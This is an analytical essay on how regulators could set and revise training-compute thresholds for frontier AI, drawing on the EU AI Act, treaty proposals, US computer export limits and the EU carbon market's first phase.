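In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly, though not to halt (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had. He committed Anthropic to giving these evaluators nearly the same access as its internal risk staff. He also asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or narrowly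 permit them, since antitrust law might otherwise forbid them. In July, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories had asked for a mechanism to pace development.

Constantin's account gives no growth rate or baseline for either call. Amodei's version of pacing, as she describes it, makes progress depend on finishing safety work, so the speed depends on how long that work takes. Companies could comply without a compute projection. A baseline would be needed only to measure how much development had slowed.

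A condition like this can be converted into a growth rate. On the illustrative path, compute grows tenfold in about 18 months. If developers paused for six months of safety work after every tenfold increase, each step would take about two years, and compute would grow by a factor of about 3.1 a year. But developers could keep building data centres during the pause and then take a larger step. A pause lowers the growth rate only if it delays the investment behind the next run, or if the rule limits the size of each step.

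### Treaty limits that fall

In the strictest proposals, the limit on training falls over time. The ban that Barnett considers builds on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement. Under that agreement, states would also move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and let other states verify that they were complying. Companies could continue to run existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

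The limit has to stay below the compute needed to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If that is D today, and developers need *a* times less compute each year, then with a safety margin of *m* the limit is

T(t) = D / (m × a^t)

Nobody knows D, so for illustration the table sets it equal to the largest run at the start of the path. It also uses a tenfold margin. If efficiency improves sixfold a year (*a* = 6), the limit falls to 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60, which would put the two-year limit between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

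At the lower end, one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would reach the limit in a little over a year. About 110 of these chips would reach the middle figure in a year. The regime would then have to monitor very small clusters and deal with distributed training, in which a developer splits a run between several sites that are each too small to be monitored.

This is why the agreement would also restrict research. If governments could slow the efficiency gain from 6 times a year to 2 times, the limit after two years would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times higher. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. Governments could track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but that would help far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

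A limit that is too high would be hard to correct, which is a good reason for a wide margin. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. Barnett adds that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may have no way to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. A notification rule could be less cautious, but a falling threshold would cover many old models. Erben and colleagues suggest that the rule might then need an extra condition, such as the date of development.

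### When a rule changes its own baseline

A threshold that only triggers duties should have little effect on the largest runs, since their developers are far above it and can't avoid the duties by training slightly smaller models. It could have more effect near the threshold, where a company that had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP might stop just below a threshold of 1.1 × 10^27. If enough companies did this, there would be fewer models just above the threshold, and a regulator that used those counts to project its workload would underestimate how many such models developers could train. A trend fitted to the largest runs would be less distorted.

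A growth cap unavoidably affects the baseline. Once the cap binds, the largest training run equals the cap, and nobody can observe what developers would have trained without it. A baseline refitted to those years would follow the cap, so the regulator has to rely on a projection from before the cap, and that projection becomes less reliable every year.

In the earlier example, an analyst estimates from only five past changes that a typical yearly shock is a factor of 1.5. Once the uncertainty in that estimate is included, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical forecast error of a factor of 1.9 after one year and 2.6 after two. A cap of 2 puts the largest run 2.3 times below the 4.6 baseline after one year and 5.3 times below it after two. The gap is barely larger than the typical forecast error after one year but about twice as large after two, so by then the regulator could be fairly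 confident that the cap had slowed growth. The length of the delay would still be very uncertain. If the two-year baseline is wrong by a factor of 2.6 in either direction, the delay of 2.4 years could be anything from 1.0 to 3.8 years.

Other evidence could narrow that range. Idle chips at the leading companies, or larger training runs in countries without a cap, would suggest that those companies could have trained larger models. But companies that expect a cap to last will order fewer chips, and some may move their largest runs abroad. Chip purchases from the first months after the announcement would probably be better evidence of the path compute would have taken without the cap than later purchases, because companies would still be receiving hardware they ordered before it.

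## When should the baseline be revised, and by whom?

A regulator should probably update the baseline every six months, on dates that developers know in advance, and have a permanent technical staff gather data between updates. It can reset the starting value each time but should change the growth rate more slowly. No compute law now in force has such a timetable. The closest precedent is the US limit on exports of powerful computers, which the government did not change for three and a half years and then raised five times in two and a half years. Officials justified the last increase with a computer-industry forecast that soon proved wrong.

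### What a review examines

Erben and colleagues want each review to consider the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence of better algorithms. These can conflict, since a high count is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms may be a reason to lower it. A jump in capability without a matching rise in compute suggests that compute has become a worse guide to capability, which no new threshold would fix. Erben and colleagues don't say how to weigh the three factors, but since they aim to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models, the count would normally have to take priority.

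Regulators would also learn from the models they had already examined. If evaluations kept finding little risk in those models, Erben and colleagues would take this as a sign that the threshold is too low.

Evidence about algorithms is the hardest to get, because testing them at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authorities could pay for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one innovation at a time and measure how much performance drops. Without such studies, a review would have to rely on published estimates of the annual efficiency gain, which range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

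The six-month interval explains the study's advice to allow for a doubling. Compute that grows four to five times a year grows 2 to 2.2 times in six months. If the threshold stays constant between reviews, the regulator has to choose which day it should be right for. Suppose the regulator wants to cover the 15 models a year that fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. A threshold that is right on the first day covers about 20 models a year by the end of the period. One that is right on the last day starts at 10 or 11. Aiming for the middle gives about 13 at the start and 17 at the end, which most regulators could probably accept.

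### Fixed dates or continuous assessment

The study's summary recommends that the enforcement authority review the baseline twice a year, with advice from technical experts. The main text leans towards continuous assessment by a dedicated body, which could respond quickly to a breakthrough and build up expertise that a committee that met only occasionally would lack. The two proposals differ mostly in emphasis, since under the summary's proposal expert bodies would also follow developments and could call an early review.

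Fixed dates let companies time their projects and disclosures around each review. Under continuous assessment, a company may face duties it had no reason to expect, and the regulator needs more permanent staff and clear procedures to remain accountable. Companies could also try to move the threshold by disclosing capabilities they do not intend to deploy.

It seems better to monitor the data continuously but change the baseline only on fixed dates. Most of the benefits that Erben and colleagues describe come from having permanent experts who follow the data, which doesn't require changing the baseline every month. For real surprises, they suggest an emergency procedure, with a minimum period between changes to stop the regulator from using it routinely.

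It may also be better for one body to estimate the frontier and another to set the threshold. An understaffed regulator has an incentive to favour a high estimate, because a higher threshold means fewer models to examine. In the EU, the Scientific Panel could publish the estimate, and the Commission could set the threshold and explain any departure from the estimate.

### Reasons for an early revision

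Erben and colleagues do not specify what should trigger an early review. One option is to publish an error band around the path and call a review when the largest run leaves it. In the earlier example using Farmer and Lafond's formula, a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.9 after a year. If errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a band extending a factor of two either way would give a false alarm more than a quarter of the time. Widening the band to a factor of 3.6 would reduce this to about one time in twenty. But if growth fell from 4.6 times a year to 3 times, the largest run would take three years to leave the wider band.

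Missing data could also make the baseline look too high. By November 2026, a path starting at Grok 4's training compute and growing by a factor of 4.6 a year had reached more than seven times the compute of the largest run with a public estimate, but developers may well have trained larger models. A regulator should compare the path with the figures developers report to it, and treat a long gap in those figures as a reason to request more data.

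A new definition of training compute is a clearer reason to revise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring it, and that most estimates include only the final pre-training run. Suppose a law starts to count post-training as well, which added 1 per cent to the largest run's compute two years ago but doubles it today. The path's current value doubles, and its growth rate rises from 4.6 to about 6.5 times a year because post-training compute grew faster than the rest. Multiplying the old path by two would correct its current level but leave its slope too low, so the regulator has to recalculate past years under the new definition.

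The regulator should be more cautious with new compute estimates for past models. If the growth rate is calculated from two training runs five years apart, halving the estimate for the later run lowers the rate from 4.6 to 4.0 times a year and halves the projection's starting value. The regulator should correct its records at once but change the threshold only at the next review. Otherwise, a developer that had correctly judged its model to be below the threshold could find that it had missed a notification deadline.

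Of the reasons to revise the baseline, a break in the trend is the hardest to recognise. Erben and colleagues describe two breaks that would undermine their framework. Developers might keep improving old base models with methods that need little compute, in which case a compute threshold would stop working altogether. Or algorithms might improve faster than compute grows, and the threshold would have to come down. They saw no sign of the first in their data, but GPT-5 was at least a partial example, since it very likely used less training compute than its predecessor.

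One unusual year should change the growth rate only a little. If compute had grown 4.6 times a year for five years and then doubled in the sixth, the six-year average would be 4.0 times a year. The regulator would lower the starting value to the actual frontier and project growth of 4.0 times a year from there. If it used only the latest year, it would project another doubling, and the threshold would be 2.3 times too low a year later if growth returned to 4.6 times a year.

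### How much notice developers need

Erben and colleagues estimate that companies start planning infrastructure for large models 3 to 12 months before training, and that training usually takes 2 to 6 months. A project can therefore last from 5 to 18 months. A threshold that grows by a factor of 4.6 each year would increase almost tenfold in 18 months.

The study's suggested non-binding ranges would help with this planning. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP today, growth of four to five times a year would put it at 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^26 in six months, 4 to 5 × 10^26 in a year and 8 to 11 × 10^26 in 18 months. These ranges are too narrow because they allow for different growth rates but not for irregular growth. With a typical forecast error of a factor of 1.9, the range for one year ahead would be about 2.4 to 8.5 × 10^26. A regulator that published the narrow ranges would often have to set thresholds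 outside them, and companies would learn to ignore them.

Increases in the threshold need less notice than decreases. If the threshold rises during a project, the developer has at worst prepared for duties that no longer apply. If it falls, a model planned to stay below it may need evaluations and security measures that the developer hasn't budgeted for. A regulator could let increases take effect immediately and delay decreases by about a year, except in an emergency.

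Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, list three main barriers to updating: uncertainty for companies, fear that an agency will extend the law too far, and doubt that it has the necessary expertise. They recommend regular reviews with consistent timelines, a named body with enough resources, and a purpose clause that limits future changes. Such a clause might restrict the law to models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. The clause would also settle whether the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models or a level of danger, which the EU's updating clause leaves open.

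### Models already trained

Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the models it now covers. Of the 34 known models now covered (Epoch AI's public list plus Grok 4), at least 23 would fall below the new threshold if the estimates are right. The change is reasonable if the aim is to examine new frontier models, but some of the 23 may still have many users.

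A rule that applies the threshold in force when training began would keep those models covered. On its own, it would do so for as long as they remained on the market, even if nobody thought them dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting individual models, for instance if a model has not contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or if people have stopped using it. The exemption could be automatic or require evidence, and it could be temporary.

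*Legal Considerations* describes a related approach, in which a model leaves the frontier category once regulators understand it well enough. American chemicals law works somewhat like this. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs permission. An AI regulator would still need a test for whether it understood a model well enough. A practical compromise would be to end evaluation duties for a model that passed the test, but require incident reports until its developer withdrew it.

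Lowering a threshold creates the opposite problem, because it can bring many old models under the rules at once. The regulator could exempt models developed before a certain date, but that would defeat the purpose if it lowered the threshold because it had found models of that size to be dangerous.

### Statute or regulation

*Legal Considerations* compares putting a US definition in a statute with putting it in a regulation. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but it takes a lot of effort to pass. An agency can change a regulation more easily and usually knows more about the subject. Congress can combine the two approaches by defining the category broadly in a statute and having an agency set the details.

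Regulation is still slow compared with the growth of training compute. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite and answer comments, and publish a final rule, which takes from several months to several years. The rule then takes effect 30 to 60 days later. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the whole process took a year, the largest training run would be 4.6 times as large by the end of it, and twice-yearly reviews would be impossible.

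An agency can speed this up by skipping some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on AI chip sales to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline. Alternatively, the statute could contain the formula and have the agency publish the resulting number. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a simple version of this, an inflation adjustment. A formula for compute would need more judgment, because there is no official index of training runs.

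How much Congress can delegate depends partly on how clearly it does so. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the effect with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". The Department of Energy read the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, while manufacturers thought motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to qualify. In 2011, a court accepted the department's reading as reasonable. Today, a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless it found that Congress had given the department the power to define the term.

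If a federal law set a capability-equivalent threshold, covering any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, companies could likewise challenge an agency that published a lower compute figure each year without express authority. Even an agency allowed to update the figure might not be allowed to switch to a measure of capability. Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political significance, and the choice of which AI models to regulate could well be such a matter. A statute could reduce this risk by naming the agency, the factors it must consider and the other measures it may adopt. It should also limit the agency's discretion, because the Supreme Court may start to require Congress to give more guidance when it delegates power.

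### The computer export limits

The American export controls limited a computer's speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), rather than total operations. But regulators had much the same problem, because ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. In 1992, exporters needed a licence for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2002, the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000. In *Export Controls* (2002), the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, counted seven revisions since 1993. The nearly thousandfold rise over eight years averages about 2.4 times a year, much slower than the recent growth in training compute.

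The table shows the licence limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. It combines figures from GAO and from the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
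| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The 1996 limit relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. The study tried to establish which computers the government could still control. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), it concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. The government set the limit for civilian buyers at 7,000 about a year before computers at that level were forecast to become uncontrollable. For military buyers it chose 2,000, well below the level the study considered uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that figure.

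GAO mainly criticized the study for having no empirical evidence for its claim about when computers became uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues assumed this happened after two years of open sales, because manufacturers might by then have lost track of customers' old machines. But they did not estimate what tracking those machines would cost, and they said tracking could become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. That range was too wide for anyone to tell in 1997 whether the forecast was right.

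GAO also objected that the study had not assessed how countries of concern might use such computers for military purposes, although its assignment included this. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect enough data. The administration raised the limits anyway, without assessing the threat itself.

The Commerce Department defended the decision by citing rapid technological change and the wide availability of computers. GAO found that in 1998 countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Both claims can be true, because American machines could be hard to track even if foreign ones were hard to buy. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers had 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS in 2004, which supports the general direction of the forecast but does not show that 1997 was the right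 date.

The higher limits helped cut the number of licence applications the Commerce Department approved from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, though GAO cautioned that other changes may have contributed. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. That was illegal under the new rules too, so the higher limits cannot fully explain it. The same reform had made exporters responsible for judging whether a buyer was civilian.

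### The forecast for 2002

In 1997, Congress responded to concerns about the exports by passing a law that required the president to justify each increase in the limit. He had to report on the foreign availability of computers up to the new limit, all their potential military uses and the effect on national security. GAO found the justifications inadequate in *Export Controls* (2000), *Export Controls* (2001) and again in 2002. The law allowed an increase even if the report was inadequate. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance before any further change.

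The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry coalition. The president's report predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to that speed, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted the companies and found that, as of May, only Unisys was making such a server. Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because there was too little software and demand.

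The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign availability. Officials told GAO that they had not done one because industry had made its case informally. The department still maintained that its review was thorough. The State Department defended the increase by arguing that buyers could link smaller computers together to get the same power. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked computers were not an adequate substitute for a single powerful one.

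AI regulators are likely to depend on industry in the same way, because developers know most about their next training runs and benefit from a higher threshold. A regulator could ask for chip orders and construction plans instead of opinions, and compare each company's past forecasts with what it later trained. Mistakes would also be easier to correct than they were for the export officials. A regulator that raises a notification threshold too far can lower it and still examine models that remain in use, whereas a computer sold abroad is hard to get back.

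### Changing the measure

By 2000, the main problem with the computer limits was their unit, MTOPS. GAO reported that people had linked uncontrolled computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Government experts and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was outdated, partly because it could not account for such systems. Raising the limit would not have helped, since a buyer could have linked more machines.

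In a second Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer wrote that for any limit to work, there must be important security problems that only high-performance computers can solve, countries of concern must be able to pursue them, and some feature of the machines must make control possible. Reviewers of an AI threshold could similarly check whether training compute still identifies the models that matter before they consider the number.

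The legal requirements slowed changes. The 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed to countries such as China. An increase in that notification level took effect only six months after the president justified it to Congress. In August 2000, the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notification level was not due to reach 28,000 until February 2001. By then, the president had announced a licence limit of 85,000.

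Replacing the unit of measurement took even longer. The first Stanford study concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, approved a replacement called adjusted peak performance in December 2005. It counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives the result in weighted trillions of operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought the United States might need Congress's approval to adopt it, because the law stated its reporting requirements in MTOPS. California and New York have likewise written training operations into their AI statutes, so their legislatures would have to approve a change to another measure.

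## What happens when projections compete?

Competing projections give every party to a dispute a number to cite, but there is little evidence that they have kept compute thresholds from changing. Some of the disagreement arises because the same name is used for different quantities, and a regulator can remove that part by defining its terms. The rest grows as projections extend further into the future. In the worked example below, a single threshold works tolerably on slow, medium and fast growth paths for about two years, but not for three. The EU's carbon market shows what can go wrong when governments that benefit from a high projection also make it.

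### Where the rival numbers come from

Kumar and Manning's growth rate for total AI compute is an average of two others. Past data gave 6.3 times a year, and a forecast by Romeo Dean gave 3.4. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other:

(6.3 + 3 × 3.4) / 4 ≈ 4.1

Over three years, compute grows 250-fold at the higher rate, 39-fold at the lower and about 70-fold at their weighted average. The weights are a judgement. The alternative averages tested, 3.7-fold and 4.9-fold a year, correspond to weighting the higher and lower rates one to nine and one to one.

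The two rates also measure different things. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected growth of 3.4 times a year for the leading AI company alone. He multiplied growth in the world's stock of AI chips, 2.25 times a year, by growth in that company's share of the stock, 1.5 times a year. Kumar and Manning applied the 3.4 figure to AI as a whole, but companies' shares cannot all grow at once. If they had used 2.25 instead, their average would have been about 3.3.

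Dean's own figures partly support the figure of 3.4. He estimates that the main developers of advanced AI, including those in China, together used about 23 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and he projects 77 per cent for the end of 2027. Their share would therefore also grow by a factor of 1.5 a year, which makes 3.4 about right for the companies that train most of the largest models. But 3.4 cannot hold through 2028, the last year of Kumar and Manning's forecast, because the companies' combined share would then reach 115 per cent.

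Projections also depend on the period used to estimate growth. The growth rate for newly sold chips fell from about 6 times a year in 2023 to 2.5 recently, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that growth in global AI compute will keep slowing, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If growth fell steadily from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 over five years, global compute would grow about 12-fold, compared with about 50-fold at a constant 2.2.

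| Growth per year | What grows | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | Compute used for AI | Past data | Kumar and Manning |
| 3.4 | The leading company's compute | To the end of 2027 | Dean |
| 2.25 | The world's stock of AI compute | To the end of 2027 | Dean |
| 2.5 | Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| 3.4 | Global AI compute | Historical | Europe 2031 |
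| 2.2 | Global AI compute | Now | Europe 2031 |
| 1.25 | Global AI compute | By 2031 | Europe 2031 |
| 5 | Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |

Someone could quote any of these as the growth of "AI compute". The figure of 3.4 appears twice, once for one company's future growth and once for the world's past growth. Only the last row measures the size of training runs, which is what a regulator needs to set a threshold.

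Estimates of the share of AI compute that goes to training conflict in a similar way. Kumar and Manning cite two figures for the same year, 40 per cent from Dean and 90 per cent from an Epoch AI model. Dean's figure is what he calls a best guess, and it covers only OpenAI. It is weak evidence about other companies, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

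Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model in which an imaginary planner divides computing power between training AI and running it, so as to maximise people's consumption over time. The 90 per cent share is the planner's best choice under the model's assumptions, not a measurement. The model also puts all the training compute into one continuously growing run, whereas Kumar and Manning divide their budget among many separate models.

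Different categories explain about half of the gap. Dean's breakdown for 2025 assigns 40 per cent of compute to training runs, 20 per cent to generating synthetic data, 5 per cent to experiments and 35 per cent to running models. *GATE* has only two categories, and if data generation and experiments count as training, Dean's training share rises to 65 per cent. Under the Commission's guidelines, which count synthetic data but not failed experiments, it would be up to 60 per cent. Projections would differ less if a regulator defined training compute before asking for them.

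### The case against competing projections

The argument that rival projections undermine a threshold has three steps. Each party cites the path that suits it. Whichever path the regulator then picks looks arbitrary, so the losing parties can challenge it in court. Meanwhile, the old threshold stays in force, which benefits whoever prefers it.

When projections compete, a company that wanted fewer duties could cite the higher growth rate, and a group that wanted more oversight could cite the lower one. If the largest run kept a constant share of AI compute, growth of 6.3 times a year would justify a threshold after three years more than six times as high as growth of 3.4 times a year would.

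The delay has also occurred in the EU, in what Bertuzzi calls a test of how well the Act can adapt while remaining predictable. But reports on the dispute do not suggest that conflicting forecasts caused the delay. The projections all show many more models passing 10^25 FLOP, so they hardly disagree on the immediate question. A better forecast would not settle the harder disagreement, which is over whether the threshold should track the frontier or a level of danger.

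American courts can set aside an agency's rule as arbitrary, but they mainly ask whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. They do not require the forecast to come true. A regulator that published the rival projections, said which quantity each one measured and gave its reasons could defend its threshold in court much more easily than one that only announced a number. Lawmakers could also remove the incentive to delay by having the threshold rise by a preset step whenever the regulator missed a review.

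### Strategic disclosure

Developers supply much of the data behind these projections and are subject to the resulting threshold. Erben and colleagues consider three ways of adjusting a threshold: a link to the largest training runs, regular reviews and continuous assessment. They warn of strategic disclosure under all three.

A company can have an incentive either to announce a very large training run or to keep quiet about it. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run, announcing a larger one raises the threshold for everyone. The company's largest model is still covered, but some of its smaller ones may no longer be. Keeping quiet leaves the threshold low, which adds little burden for the company if its own models would be covered anyway, and may leave smaller competitors with extra duties.

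How far one company can move the threshold depends on the rule. Suppose a company reports half the true compute of this year's largest run, and that run still ranks first. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be half as high as it should be. If the regulator instead fits a trend line to the largest run from each of the past five years, next year's projected value would still be too low by a factor of 1.7, because the latest point strongly affects the slope. Fitting the line to the ten largest models of each year would reduce the error to about 5 per cent. A trend is therefore much safer than the largest run as a reference only if the regulator fits it to enough models.

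Developers withhold compute figures, as the lack of public estimates for the closed models of 2026 shows, but their motive is less clear. They have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, and neither Erben and colleagues nor the reports on the EU dispute describe a company withholding a figure to move a threshold. No law in force ties its threshold to the frontier, so withholding a figure could so far have helped a company only by influencing a discretionary review.

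Erben and colleagues suggest several checks on what developers report. Developers would have to estimate their compute twice, once from their hardware and once from their model design, and a large mismatch would prompt questions. The regulator would also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute and protect employees who report violations. Cloud companies could supply usage data, although it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the authorities demand it.

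These checks would work better against false figures than against true ones that a company releases at a convenient moment. Mandatory confidential reporting on fixed dates would deal with most of that timing problem. Honest estimates could still differ under these checks. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent either way, so two acceptable estimates of the same training run could differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

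### The carbon market's first phase

The EU Emissions Trading System is a test case for the argument because projections determined who received valuable assets. Since January 2005, the system has limited carbon dioxide emissions from power stations and heavy industry by requiring an allowance for each tonne emitted. In the first phase, which ran through 2007, each member state proposed how many allowances its companies would receive, nearly all of them free, and the European Commission reviewed the plans.

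Governments relied heavily on projected emissions, and the data behind the projections were poor because most sites had no verified emissions records. A government that expected high growth could justify giving its own companies more allowances. The companies, which supplied much of the data, also had an incentive to favor high projections.

The verified figures for 2005 emerged in April and May 2006. Companies had emitted about 2.01 billion tonnes and received allowances for about 2.09 billion, a surplus of roughly 4 per cent. The price of an allowance fell from around €30 to less than half that within weeks. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, partly because companies generally could not save their allowances for the next phase.

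The surplus could have come from inflated projections, from companies cutting emissions because allowances were expensive, or from both. In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) tested these explanations by estimating what companies would have emitted without the system, based on earlier emissions, economic growth and trends in energy use. They concluded that some governments had issued too many allowances and that companies had also reduced emissions, by very roughly 50 to 100 million tonnes a year.

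Adding those reductions to the verified figure gives emissions of 2.06 to 2.11 billion tonnes without the system. The allowances, at 2.09 billion, were within about 1.5 per cent of either end of that range, so the projections were not far off in total. But governments had set the caps so close to projected emissions that an error of one or two per cent decided whether the caps had any effect. A cap on the growth of training compute would have the same weakness if it sat just below the baseline. A notification threshold would avoid this problem because a small error would move only a few models across it.

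For the next phase, from 2008 to 2012, the Commission judged the national plans using the verified emissions and its own growth forecasts. It cut Poland's proposed total by about 27 per cent and Estonia's by about 48 per cent. Both countries sued. In 2009, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions because the law left the choice of data and method to the member states, and the Commission had replaced their analysis with its own. The Court of Justice upheld the rulings in 2012.

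Competing projections can therefore lead to successful lawsuits, but Poland and Estonia won because the Commission had exceeded its powers, not because its forecast was worse than theirs. The AI Act gives the Commission itself the power to amend the threshold, so a government could not use the same argument. The case is more useful as a warning to lawmakers who give the power to project and the power to decide to different bodies without specifying whose projection prevails.

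### Ways to settle a dispute

An independent official forecaster would settle which projection counts. Britain has used one for its public finances since 2010, when it created the Office for Budget Responsibility so that ministers would no longer control the official forecasts. A forecaster for compute would need developers' confidential figures, or it would have the same incomplete data as everyone else. Its independence would remove the suspicion that the regulator had chosen a convenient number, but compute growth would be just as hard to predict.

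A regulator could avoid choosing a single model by agreeing in advance to average the competing projections, but the result depends on whether it uses the mean or the median. Suppose three projections have compute growing 3, 4.6 and 6 times a year. Over three years, compute would grow by factors of 27, 97 and 216, which have a mean of 113 and a median of 97. Adding a fourth projection of tenfold yearly growth raises the mean to 335 but the median only to 157. The median is harder to manipulate but not immune, so the regulator should decide who may submit projections before it sees any of them.

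Averaging also assumes that the projections' errors are at least partly independent. Kumar and Manning used Dean's forecast, Europe 2031 draws heavily on it, and most of the other estimates rely on Epoch AI's data. Averaging them all would count some of the same assumptions several times.

Publishing scores for past forecasts would give forecasters a reason to be accurate. Dean's can already be partly scored, and two of his projections look good. In April 2025, he projected that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 18 million Nvidia H100s by the end of that year, and Epoch AI has since put the total at around 20 million. He also expected the leading company to use 9 per cent of the world's AI compute between July 2025 and February 2026, which is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

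Dean's forecast for the largest run is the one needed to set a threshold, but it is much harder to judge. He expected a run of 10^27 FLOP to finish by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10^27 by February 2026. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26. Either his forecast was several times too high or developers have not disclosed their largest runs. Such forecasts could be scored only if a regulator released the true figures after a delay, perhaps without naming the companies. There would then at least be a record of how accurate an industry's forecasts were when it made them to support its case, as with the one behind the last increase in the American computer export limits.

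A rule based on observed data needs the least forecasting. The carbon market moved in this direction. In 2013, the EU replaced the national plans with a single cap that fell by a fixed amount each year. The fixed path did not prevent a new surplus after the financial crisis. Since 2019, the system has therefore automatically held back allowances when the number in circulation exceeds a set level, which doesn't require anyone to agree on a forecast.

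The equivalent for compute would be a threshold that the regulator recalculates from reported training runs. It would always lag behind the frontier, and the parties would still argue about what counts as training compute. But they would have to settle that definition only once, whereas they could dispute future growth at every review.

### A threshold for three paths

A regulator may not need to decide which projection is right if it can find a threshold that works under all of them. Suppose it must set a threshold now that will apply in two years. The largest run today uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and developers release 15 new models a year in each tenfold range of compute. The regulator wants to cover about 15 models a year but would accept anything from 10 to 20. The table shows how many models four candidate thresholds would cover if training compute grows by a factor of 3, 4.6 or 6 each year.

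| Threshold in two years (FLOP) | Growth of 3 | Growth of 4.6 | Growth of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10^26 (a tenth of the slow path) | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| 9 × 10^26 (compromise) | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 1.1 × 10^27 (a tenth of the medium path) | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| 1.8 × 10^27 (a tenth of the fast path) | 6 | 12 | 15 |

Each of the three thresholds based on a single path misses the target range on at least one of the other paths. The compromise threshold stays within the range on all three, as does any threshold from about 8.4 to 9.7 × 10^26. The compromise is slightly below the medium-path threshold, which would cover too few models if growth were slow. Supporters of all three projections could accept the compromise without agreeing on the growth rate.

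The method has a time limit. If the regulator will accept between *a* and *b* models, with *n* models in each tenfold range, a suitable threshold exists only while

(fastest growth / slowest growth)^t ≤ 10^((b − a)/n)

Here the fastest rate is twice the slowest and the right-hand side is about 4.6, so the limit is 2.2 years. No threshold set three years ahead keeps the number of covered models between 10 and 20 on all three paths. A regulator willing to cover anywhere from 8 to 25 models could set a threshold up to 3.8 years ahead.

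The older a regulator's data, the less time it has before the projected paths spread too far apart. A regulator that relied on Grok 4's estimate in November 2026, for example, would have only about ten months left.

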